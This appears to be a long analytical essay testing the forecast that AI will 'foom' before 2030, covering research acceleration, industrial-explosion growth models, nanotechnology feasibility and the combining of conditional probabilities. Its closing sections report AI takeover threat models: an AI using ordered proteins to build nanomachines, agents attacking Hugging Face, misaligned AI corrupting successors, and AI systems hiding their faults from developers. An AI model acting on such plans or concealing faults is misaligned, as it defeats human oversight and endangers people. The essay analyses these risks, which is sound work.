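A project's doubling time matters much more than its starting size. A project that is ten times smaller needs only about 3.3 more doublings to catch up, which takes over three years if it doubles every year but little more than three months if it doubles every month. How short the doubling time could be depends on how fast machines can build more machines. At 30 per cent growth a year, which already meets Davidson's definition of "explosive growth", a project that started with 1 per cent would need about 20 years to catch up.

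The formula also assumes that the rest of the world carries on as before. If everyone else's output doubled every 15 months while the project's doubled every 12, the project would take 33 years to grow from 1 per cent of total output to half. If everyone else matched the project's growth rate, its share would stop rising.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. The post calls its conclusions speculative and tentative.

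A large country starts much closer to the goal than a company does. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If a country with that share doubled its output every year, as Binder expects of a fully automated economy, and the rest of the world took two years to match that pace, the country would end up with about 56 per cent. A company that started with 1 per cent and had the same two-year head start would end up with less than 4 per cent.

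Two years is a long head start by current standards. In May 2026 the best Chinese model was about 6.6 months behind the best American one. If the lead in automated industry were equally long, a country with a quarter of world output would have to double its output about every four months to reach half before the others caught up. A company with 1 per cent would have to double its output every month. The lead in industry could be longer or shorter than the lead in AI, since a follower with slightly worse AI might have more robots or build power stations faster.

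A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The formula supports the claim about timing. A country with half a per cent of world output that doubled its output every month would reach 50 per cent in under eight months. But it is a lot to assume that nobody would attack or impose an embargo, because other governments could see what was happening and would have a strong reason to intervene. If output doubled only once a year, they would have nearly eight years to do so.

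Another objection applies even if nobody is hostile. The leader would grow fastest by using existing firms' machines, skills and knowledge, and those firms can ask for a share of the gains. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it could demand a large part of the profits from any better machine that the leader's AI helped it design. If the leader refused, ASML could wait a few months and make a deal with the runner-up.

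If the leader's foreign partners gain a dollar for every extra dollar of output the leader gains, the leader can never overtake the rest of the world, however fast it grows, because the others started ahead and gain at least as much. Foreign firms could therefore keep the leader from overtaking the rest of the world by bargaining well, without refusing to cooperate.

The leader could try to buy the firms it needs, pay their suppliers to work for it, or design its own machines. But replacing a company like ASML would probably take many months, because its factories contain years of its suppliers' work and much of its knowledge is in its employees' heads. The leader would be in a far stronger position if it could stop anyone else from building equally good AI, since ASML would then gain nothing by waiting.

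Money might not protect the partners for long either. If the leader kept its best AI and machines for itself, foreign firms could become very rich in dollars and still be unable to buy what they needed to keep up. They would then have less power than their share of world output suggests.

The objection is more serious for a company than for a country. When an American AI company pays an American robot maker, the company's share of world output falls but the country's doesn't. A government can also tax both firms, give them land and electricity, and negotiate with foreign suppliers. A company that tried to outgrow the world alone would have to double every month and keep nearly all the gains from its trade with other firms. A large country could grow more slowly, but it would still need either foreign suppliers who accepted a small share of the gains or enough time to replace them.

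## Check how fast the physical world could be rebuilt

Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else depends mostly on how quickly its output can double. People who expect AI to rebuild the physical world soon have two different technologies in mind. One is an *industrial explosion*, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating pace. The other is molecular nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's main example. An argument for one may not support the other. Tesla's Shanghai car factory, a famously quick project, took 168 days to build, so only nanotechnology could fit the timescale of weeks in Yudkowsky's 2008 definition.

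### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar set out the case for a fast physical build-out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanotechnology replaces the robots.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive, that better management would make firms three times as productive, and that the number of people doing physical work would double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to a one-time tenfold gain. A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could happen within a few years.

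That looks too high. According to Damon Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a plant at the 90th percentile of a typical manufacturing industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, which would add perhaps 15 to 20 per cent to output. That is far less than a factor of three, although his measure counts machines and materials as well as labour. Making ten times as many goods would also take far more steel and electricity, which better advice to workers would not supply.

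In the second stage, growth depends on how quickly robots can build more robots. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the first doubling after full automation would take about a year.

One way compares the value of the factories and machines in American manufacturing with the value that manufacturing adds in a year. For 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of output, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both amounts should be in trillions. Binder, using the same agency's data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of that, which is plausible, while $5.4 billion would be one part in 5,000. The slip doesn't change the ratio, because it affects both numbers equally:

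5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

This is how long manufacturing would take to produce new capital worth as much as its existing stock if the new machines stood idle in the meantime. If they started work at once, the stock would grow by 48 per cent a year, continuously compounded, and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year and has to be replaced, growth falls to 38 per cent and doubling takes 1.8 years.

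Davidson and Hadshar then lower their estimate from two years to one. The ratio doesn't account for human labour, which is roughly half the cost of new capital, but they think running factories day and night would more than offset this. Most of the reduction comes from their guess that superhuman management could speed things up by a factor of two to four.

The other method starts with the value of a robot's work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker could do the work of six, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets a similar result, a return of 200 per cent a year. But the earnings still have to be turned into another robot. Production growing at this pace would soon exceed the capacity of existing robot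 factories, and new ones usually take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They settle on about a year, though one passage of their appendix gives "a few years".

### Binder's method in a two-good economy

Manufacturing can't keep doubling by itself for long, because it needs mines, power stations and railways. Binder's calculation covers all of them, using *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The latest full set describes 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace the workers, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything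 it made.

For example, an imaginary economy has only two goods, machines and power stations. They make more of both, and nothing wears out.

| Making one of these each year | Machines needed | Power stations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Power station | 1 | 2/3 |

Suppose the economy has 120 machines and 60 power stations. In a year, it can use 60 machines and 20 power stations to make 120 new machines, and the other 60 machines and 40 power stations to make 60 new power stations. It then has 240 machines and 120 power stations, so its output can double every year. No other mix of machines and power stations can sustain faster growth. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest sustainable growth rate for any number of goods.

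In the full calculation, *x* is the list of every industry's output, and the growth rate *g* satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Table *A* lists the materials that industries use up, *D* lists the equipment that wears out, and *B* lists the equipment each industry needs for a given output. In the two-good economy, *A* and *D* are zero, and *g* is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of *B*. That eigenvalue is 1, so *g* is also 1.

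Real economies don't start with the best mix. Suppose this one has 40 machines and 60 power stations. A patient planner would spend the first year making 80 machines and no power stations, which brings the totals to 120 and 60. After that, both double every year. The number of power stations therefore takes two years to double and one more year to double again. If the planner made only power stations from the start, their number would double in 18 months but take four and a half years to quadruple, compared with three years under the patient plan.

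### What the calculation gives

Binder's yearly doubling assumes 2017 production methods. The table shows how the figure changes as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds realistic costs. The paper assumes that plants run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
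| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption, under a standard rule for saving | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder's August 2026 article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. We now consume about four fifths of ours. He expects countries and companies to reinvest more than half, because whoever consumed less would soon outgrow the others.

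Results for other countries are fairly similar. Using coarser data on 18 rich countries, Binder finds an average doubling time of 1.3 years after excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts. Germany is slowest, at 1.8 years. He couldn't find reliable data for China but expects its doubling time to be somewhat shorter, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

In Binder's technical tables, making robots and chips ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from 11 months to a year and a half. That is still explosive growth by any economist's standard, but the slowdown is too large to support his claim in the August article that such a cost increase wouldn't significantly affect growth.

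Energy is a bigger problem than metals. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so more expensive ores would matter little, but growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, Binder's estimate of the growth rate falls to 0.45 per year, a doubling time of about 18 months. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so an all-solar economy on present technology would grow more slowly than that.

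All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. At the fastest growth, machinery would be about 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent now. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the quickest way to shift from today's mix to the fastest-growing one without letting anyone's consumption fall. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. It takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Even if the economy reinvests everything, electricity can't double within two years of full automation.

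The calculation also implies that, with present production methods, even perfect robots directed by a perfect planner would need years to double the world's electricity supply.

### Why better machines don't get factories down to weeks

Binder also considers how superhuman AI might improve on the methods of 2017. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. Machines needn't last thirty years if each will soon be a tiny part of a growing stock, so AI could build cheaper ones that wear out sooner. Some old methods would also become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less machinery for each tonne of steel. Together, such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

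After that, delays become the main limit. Suppose a machine produces *k* times its own value each year, and everything it makes takes a time *L* to begin work. The growth rate then satisfies

*g* = *k* × e<sup>−*gL*</sup>

If *L* is three months, roughly the average wait for materials in a factory that takes six months to build, and *k* is 1, output doubles in about ten months. Improving the machines tenfold, so that *k* is 10, shortens this to about two months. To double output every week with the same delay, each machine would have to make about 300,000 times its own value every year. If the delay were also one week, 72 times would be enough. Rebuilding the world in weeks therefore depends on building things in days, because better machines can't make up for slow construction.

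Some construction could become that quick. Binder's study of cheap power describes a solar farm made of thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers roll over their fields, with every part designed to last one year. Today a solar power supply takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself and its supply chain. The film version could double in ten days to a month, including the factories that make it. But it requires solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, might limit growth more. In a comment on the series, an engineer suggested making the machines smaller. Many industrial processes speed up as they shrink, and he calculated that machines a fifth of the usual size could double in about five weeks.

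Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience. Costs in the economy as a whole have halved for about every three doublings of production, and they assume that halving the cost of robots lets them multiply twice as fast. If the first three doublings of the number of robots take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. The doubling time would fall below a week after nearly six years, when there would be about 260,000 times as many robots as at the start. Growth would be extremely fast by then, but reaching that speed would have taken years rather than weeks.

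### From possible to likely

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. A reader who reposted the interview commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The reader is right, and Binder partly concedes the point. He says the usual forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen, and he allows that this may be correct.

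He has shown that someone who expects full automation can't also expect growth of 3 per cent a year without giving a reason. Economic theory supports this. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews several kinds of growth model and finds that automating production would sharply raise growth even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not.

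The main uncertainty is whether robots will be able to do nearly all physical work. Binder argues that an AI capable of every remote job could also control a robot, since remote jobs already include animation and mechanical engineering. He adds that machines under human remote control have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, which suggests that the missing part is the controller. Both points are fair, but present robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and repairing a blast furnace is much harder. Data on physical tasks is also scarce and expensive to collect, as Davidson and Hadshar point out.

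*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its worked example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that the world's supply grows by 22 per cent a year from 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year. That starting figure is far too low, because by Binder's numbers a single server with eight AI chips performs nearly a hundred times as many operations a year. The assumed growth is also slow, and if computing power tripled every year instead, the gap between cognitive and physical automation would shrink from 80 years to about 15. The example is therefore better evidence that physical automation could lag well behind cognitive automation than that it will take most of a century.

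If Binder is right, production could grow a lot even if a few tasks can't be automated. Suppose people still have to do one task in 20. Everyone whose job was automated could move to those tasks, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes people can retrain and move to where the work is. The limit is also much lower if people have to do a larger share of the tasks. For example, it is only threefold if they have to do one in three.

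Slow construction does not stop growth either. In Binder's tables, a two-year wait for every new building still leaves a doubling time of about a year and a half. His faster estimates, of four to eight months, assume no time for permits. A government could refuse permission altogether, but Binder argues that some state or country would allow construction because the profits would be enormous and the machines could be set up almost anywhere. He does not estimate how long that would take, and a lone permissive country would have to import its first chips and machine tools from countries that might not want to sell.

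Some of Binder's readers thought the supply of those chips could be a bottleneck. One said that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be tricky, depending on whether huge spending could make up for the industry's complexity and long lead times, but still thought this unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for the long lead times by expanding chip production early, though he admitted he hadn't looked into this in detail. Another reader pointed to memory chips, which AI data centres have already made scarce, as a preview of what happens when everybody tries to build at once. Chip supply is probably the weakest part of the case for yearly doubling, because even an industry with very small sales can be essential.

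Another reader asked who would buy all this output. In the fastest-growing economy, most products are machines and buildings for making more machines and buildings, so consumers wouldn't need to buy most of them. Somebody would still have to want that expansion, and the most believable reason is rivalry between countries. If governments and investors lost interest after two or three doublings, growth would slow even without a physical limit.

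### How present rates compare

| | Recent pace | Pace in an industrial explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Robots of all kinds | The last doubling took 6 years | About a year for each doubling |
| Humanoid robots | Fewer than 100,000 ever made, as of May 2025 | More than 20 million about four years after full automation |
| Electricity | A few per cent more each year | About 19 per cent a year for the first doubling, then about 40 |
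| Large factories | One to two years to build, or 168 days at best | Three to six months to build |

Present rates of physical build-out are far below what an industrial explosion requires. The gap shows how much has to change, particularly in electricity. It isn't evidence that an explosion could never happen, because the calculations assume AI that can do all human work.

Some products have already grown about as fast as the calculations require. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years at times. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which Binder uses as a check, finds that producing 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 is plausible if demand rises very sharply. It also finds that established kinds of robot have doubled in 10 to 16 months. Spending on AI computing has grown even faster, and the 3.7-fold yearly rise at OpenAI amounts to a doubling roughly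 every six months.

But each of these was a small industry that could draw workers, materials and electricity from a much larger economy, which the economy as a whole can't do. Binder's electricity figure is therefore a better test than robot sales, because robot sales could boom for years before electricity output grew at anything like 19 per cent a year.

### What flies and rats prove

Davidson and Hadshar also look to biology to estimate how fast machines could ever reproduce. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days, while rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Some bacteria need only hours, but Forethought excludes them because organisms that simple may not be able to build anything more complicated than themselves.

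These animals are proof that no law of physics prevents complex objects with brains, muscles and senses from doubling in number within days or weeks, but not that anyone can build a machine that does the same. People did eventually build aeroplanes, but they couldn't have predicted when from the existence of birds.

The comparison also leaves out the slow work plants did to make the fly's food, which already contains energy and most of the chemicals the fly needs. A robot factory has to start with ore. Algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from air, water and sunlight, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, form large solid structures or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy.

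Binder still couldn't rule out an energy supply that doubled in several days if tiny machines did all their work in place, with no need to store or transport power. That doubling time is based only on energy limits, and nobody has designed the technology.

### Yudkowsky's route through proteins

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold and uses this to design new ones with specific shapes. It orders these proteins, and when they arrive, they assemble themselves into a simple machine. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and within days of the delivery the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

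*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a fuller version of the argument. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to make almost any kind of protein. Proteins can in turn make harder materials such as bone and wood. So a clever enough designer could use ribosomes to make proteins, use the proteins to make tools, and use the tools to place individual atoms. Natural selection never produced such tools because it can build only what is useful at every step, and a partly formed atom-placing arm would be useless.

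The supplement relies heavily on Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), which analysed gears, computers and factories made of a few thousand or million precisely placed atoms. Drexler calculated that such factories could copy themselves in about an hour. Because the machines would run on sunlight and build themselves mostly from air, they could spread almost anywhere.

If that is right, the size of the first delivery hardly matters, though some critics object that a company can post only a tiny amount of protein. A millionth of a gram that doubles every hour becomes a million tonnes after 60 doublings, or two and a half days. If each doubling takes four days, which is closer to Binder's limit, the same growth takes eight months. Either way, most of the uncertainty is about how long the first self-copying machine would take to develop.

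### The attempt to build with diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into what had happened to this research. The title comes from a later version of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which tiny diamond-like machines spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once.

The most direct attempt to build such machines was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. The collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that turns simple gases such as propane into precise diamond-like products. The researchers planned to place single molecules first, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and have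 commercial factories by 2030.

Nearly all their work was theoretical. In one paper, they simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, the tool has to form a chemical bond with the carbon and then break that bond to release it. When the simulated tool pulled away, it tended to take the carbon with it. A version with germanium atoms at the tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked reliably, which surprised titotal.

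Nobody found out which simulation was right. Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months it had a few blurred images of the diamond surface and no way to see whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with the tip of its instrument. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

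This is good evidence that the work is hard and that simulations can miss practical difficulties. The project was small and short of money, so its failure isn't good evidence that the work is impossible. titotal stresses that the failure doesn't make the idea pseudoscience. He told critics that he had investigated one proposed weapon and never claimed to have refuted AI risk as a whole.

Other designs face objections too. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a microscopic machine can't keep one part hot enough to melt material while the rest stays cool, as a 3D printer does. A machine made largely of something rare would also struggle to find enough of it outside a laboratory. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron. These objections apply to particular designs, and a machine made mostly of carbon that worked at an even temperature would avoid both.

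### Could thinking replace the experiments?

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that something can be physically possible and still be beyond the first AIs that are smarter than people. Its best guess is that a superintelligence would manage to develop nanotechnology, because the problem mostly requires thought and testing needn't take long. It adds that a thousand designs can fail as long as one works. The book's main story of an AI takeover doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

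The disagreement is mainly about how long testing would take. One sceptic, who runs a company trying to build Drexler's kind of machine, argues that the necessary data doesn't exist yet. The faster simulation methods leave out weak forces between molecules that such machines would depend on, and the more accurate methods need too much computing power. Some reactions that looked certain in simulations failed in the laboratory. Without experiments, an AI couldn't tell which of its models to trust, however long it thought. The sceptic therefore expects years of visible laboratory work.

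The other side answers that people have never come close to learning everything they could from the data they already have. A superintelligence might find better ways to simulate molecules, or choose designs that avoid the forces it can't calculate. It could also ask a laboratory for the one result it needed most, so it would still use experiments, but far fewer of them.

The sceptic has the stronger argument if the claim is that rebuilding would take days. Moriarty's team spent most of a year on the first step, and the team's main difficulty was preparing surfaces and instrument tips. Faster thinking would have helped them choose a better approach, but wouldn't have made the instruments respond sooner. The optimists' case is much stronger over several years, with thousands of robotic experiments running in parallel.

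### What protein design has settled

Yudkowsky's scenario began with protein folding, and this part has held up well. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Researchers have since used AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature, including some that bind to chosen targets and others that assemble into cages. David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design and structure prediction. Companies also make DNA and proteins to order, as Yudkowsky assumed.

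So critics can no longer object that protein folding is too hard for a computer. But solving it didn't require a superintelligence and didn't lead to nanotechnology within days. Designers can't fully predict from a protein's shape how it will move, what reactions it will speed up, or how it will behave among many other molecules. They still make many candidates and test them in the laboratory, because plenty fail.

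Nobody has publicly shown the next step, in which designed proteins build a working machine out of something stronger than protein. Nor has anyone shown such a machine building a better one. Each step has to work before the next can begin, so the protein route could take years to complete even if it is very fast afterwards.

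## Put the answers together

"AI will foom before 2030" sounds like a single forecast, but the verdict on it depends on which foom the speaker means.

In Yudkowsky's original sense, the sentence means that by the end of 2029 one project's AI will have risen within weeks far beyond everything else and delivered decades' worth of technology. In the weaker sense common in 2026, AI only has to speed up its own development enough that years of progress take months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a "foom" scenario of this weaker kind, in which AI automates its own research, reaches superhuman ability within months, and can transform the world in under a year.

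### With the 2008 meaning

The evidence supports the claim of acceleration fairly well. Estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of the threshold, and METR thinks AI has already done much to double the pace of progress at Anthropic.

The claim about speed has much weaker support. Even if AI did all the research and met no obstacles, the calculations imply it would take more than a year to reach ten times today's pace. A rise within weeks would probably need a new method that brought a sudden leap.

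Locality is doubtful because four companies were within four months of one another in May 2026. Resource acquisition is partly under way, because a leading developer already owns a great many chips, but acquiring a large share of the world's energy and labour would be harder. Build-out is the least likely to meet the deadline, because ordinary factories take months to build and nobody has made a self-copying nanomachine.

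All of this would have to happen in about three years. The forecast is very unlikely to come true in this sense, even if AI research accelerates.

### With the weaker meaning

We need to put a number on the weaker meaning to test it. A fourfold speed-up is a reasonable choice, since it would fit two years of progress into six months. We can use Chan and colleagues' figures for the returns to research effort to calculate the latest date by which AI must do all AI research for progress to be four times as fast by the end of 2029.

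| Effect of doubling the number of researchers | If research starts at the 2025 pace | If AI has already doubled that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is 2.6 times as fast | October 2028 | August 2029 |
| Progress is twice as fast | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| Progress is 1.5 times as fast | June 2027 | February 2029 |

The top row uses the averaged value from their calculation, which is unrealistically high, and the other rows keep the same ratio of returns. The right-hand column may be closer to the truth if METR is right about Anthropic, although METR measured overall capability rather than software efficiency. Every date assumes no shortage of chips or data slows the research.

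Several forecasters expect automation early enough. Chan and colleagues cite a tentative extrapolation in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The Hindustan Times reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. After METR's November findings, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project all said that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put it around 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below half, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

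Others expect much slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models can do reliably grew far more slowly than the popular forecasts imply. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI will become central to its own development, but predicts that friction will prevent an explosion, because adding agents and compute to a problem increases waste and repetition.

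So the weaker forecast could easily turn out right or wrong, depending mostly on whether full automation arrives by about 2028 and whether there are then too few chips for experiments.

| Claim | Verdict with the 2008 meaning | Verdict with the weaker meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Plausible | Plausible, and the main requirement |
| Speed | Unlikely, because it must take weeks | Possible, because months are enough |
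| Locality | Doubtful | Not required |
| Resource acquisition | Doubtful by 2030 | Not required |
| Physical build-out | Very unlikely by 2030 | Not required |

The verdicts part at speed. Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore give opposite answers to the original sentence.

### Work out the probability

The figures here are made up to illustrate the method. Suppose a reader guesses 0.5 for acceleration, 0.2 for speed, 0.5 for locality, 0.4 for resource acquisition and 0.2 for build-out. Multiplying them gives

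0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent.

That would be correct only if the claims had no bearing on one another. Now suppose the reader imagines that research has accelerated and that an AI has gone far beyond human level in three weeks, and then reconsiders the rest. Rivals have had almost no time to copy it, so locality rises to 0.8. A lone leader that far ahead could probably get the resources it wanted, so that rises to 0.8 too. With both the ability and the resources, build-out rises to 0.5. The result is eight times as high:

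0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent.

The second calculation is right because the package requires all five claims to be true together. On these figures, research accelerates and AI rises within weeks in only 10 per cent of cases, and the other three claims matter only in those cases. The reader's first guess of 0.5 for locality was an average over all cases, 90 per cent of which contain no such rise. The two guesses can both be right, because if locality holds in 80 per cent of the fast cases and about 47 per cent of the others, it holds in half of all cases.

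The 0.2 for speed must also be conditional. It should be the chance of a rise within weeks if research accelerates. The claims can go in any order, as long as each estimate assumes the earlier claims are true.

Scott Alexander gives a real example of a conditional estimate in *My AI Opinions*. He asks how long after human-level AI it would be before an AI in control of its own labs and factories could produce a century of technological progress in a year. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than two years, a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than ten, and a 75 per cent chance that it takes less than fifty. He assumes the AI has factories, so anyone who used the 25 per cent in a calculation like the one above would still need to estimate separately whether the AI could get them.

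The choice of definition can matter even more than the choice between the two methods. Yudkowsky later said that a foom lasting two years would be fast enough. If allowing two years raises speed to 0.7 but lowers locality back to 0.5, because rivals have time to catch up, the probability of the full package is 7 per cent. The weaker meaning requires little more than acceleration, so its probability could be close to 50 per cent, though lower if the speed-up might be too small or too late.

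### Which conclusions need which claims

People usually argue about foom because they care about what might follow from it. None of the four conclusions below requires every part of the foom claim to be true.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What else makes it likelier |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | AI that can outmanoeuvre them, however it became so capable | Acceleration and speed |
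| One actor dominates | A lead that rivals can't close, and a way to turn it into power | Locality, resource acquisition, or build-out with a head start |
| Policymakers have little time | AI that changes faster than laws and institutions | Acceleration or speed |
| The economy grows very fast | Physical build-out | Acceleration, if it brings capable robots sooner |

The case for urgent policy depends least on the disputed claims. If AI research were ten times as fast as now, a law that took two years to pass would come after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace, whether one company or ten were responsible. Slow construction might even make matters worse. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

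Since nobody knows how much time there is, Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and must also have a fallback if it doesn't. That is sensible advice for anyone who thinks the weaker forecast has a roughly even chance of being right.

Dominance requires a lead, but that lead could come from multiplying robots and factories faster than anyone else, without any self-improvement. Fear of such a lead could also do harm, even if the explosion would never have happened. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might threaten or attack a country they expected to pull ahead.

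Rapid growth is almost the reverse of the basement scenario, because Binder's calculation works just as well if thousands of firms own the machines.

### Could AI be dangerous without self-improvement?

Critics used to ask why Yudkowsky's institute had spent so long on recursive self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger answer that the institute was arguing against people who thought machines could never far exceed human ability, or that economic growth would continue as usual. They say the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would soon far surpass people. In their view, self-improvement was a good reason to believe this, but the danger didn't depend on it.

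They suggest that the first general AI might be too messy inside to redesign itself easily, but might still work out nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understood its own workings. They think the big lesson of the previous decade was that people might stumble into building such a system without first understanding intelligence.

Paul Christiano replied in 2022 that this missed much of the disagreement. He saw no reason to expect AI to be especially good at AI research, and guessed that machines would surpass people at 15 to 60 per cent of other tasks before surpassing them at improving AI. He expected people and machines to share the research, firms to copy one another's improvements, and progress to speed up over years.

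Soares answered that his view didn't rest on self-improvement. He thought AI might cross a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, who then advanced without redesigning their own brains. He also conceded that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused this kind of threshold with the point where self-improvement takes off.

Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's institute had once planned to build a "seed AI", a small program designed to improve itself, so self-improvement was more than a convenient argument against sceptics. The correction is fair, but it doesn't affect whether an AI could be dangerous without improving itself.

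Christiano has so far been closer to the truth about how automation would arrive. AI began to speed up research by writing ordinary code alongside people, at several companies at once. But he doesn't find this reassuring. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

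Christiano's short timescale depends on AI speeding up AI research, so it isn't independent of the acceleration claim. It is also unusual, since Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about such extreme risks think the risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for Soares's point. The agents involved came from ordinary development, and Christiano thinks their attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. However, the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or seek a complete takeover. Those differences are large, but neither concerns self-improvement.

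Full automation could also weaken human control even if progress doesn't accelerate. Chan and colleagues expect that as people take less part in AI research, they will lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. They also warn that a misaligned AI could corrupt its successors. These problems could arise in a laboratory where returns to research effort were well below the threshold and progress was slowing.

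### Does a slow rise give people more chances?

Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have argued about whether its argument needs foom. One thought it did, because only a sudden, local rise in AI capability would give people a single chance to get things right. If AI improves gradually, developers can release imperfect systems, watch how they fail and correct the next version, as they have done with chatbots. Control might still pass to machines over time, but no single release would have to be perfect.

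Others answered that people will eventually build a system capable of taking over, and that they will have only one chance to get that system right, even if progress is slow. A weaker AI that tried and failed would teach them something, but not necessarily how a stronger one would behave. If change is gradual, there may also be no clear moment when people become alarmed, and by the time the danger is obvious, too much money may depend on AI for anyone to stop.

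A slow rise in capability helps because each system is more like the one before, so the faults found in one are better evidence about the next. It doesn't help much if developers ignore those faults, or if AI systems learn to hide them.

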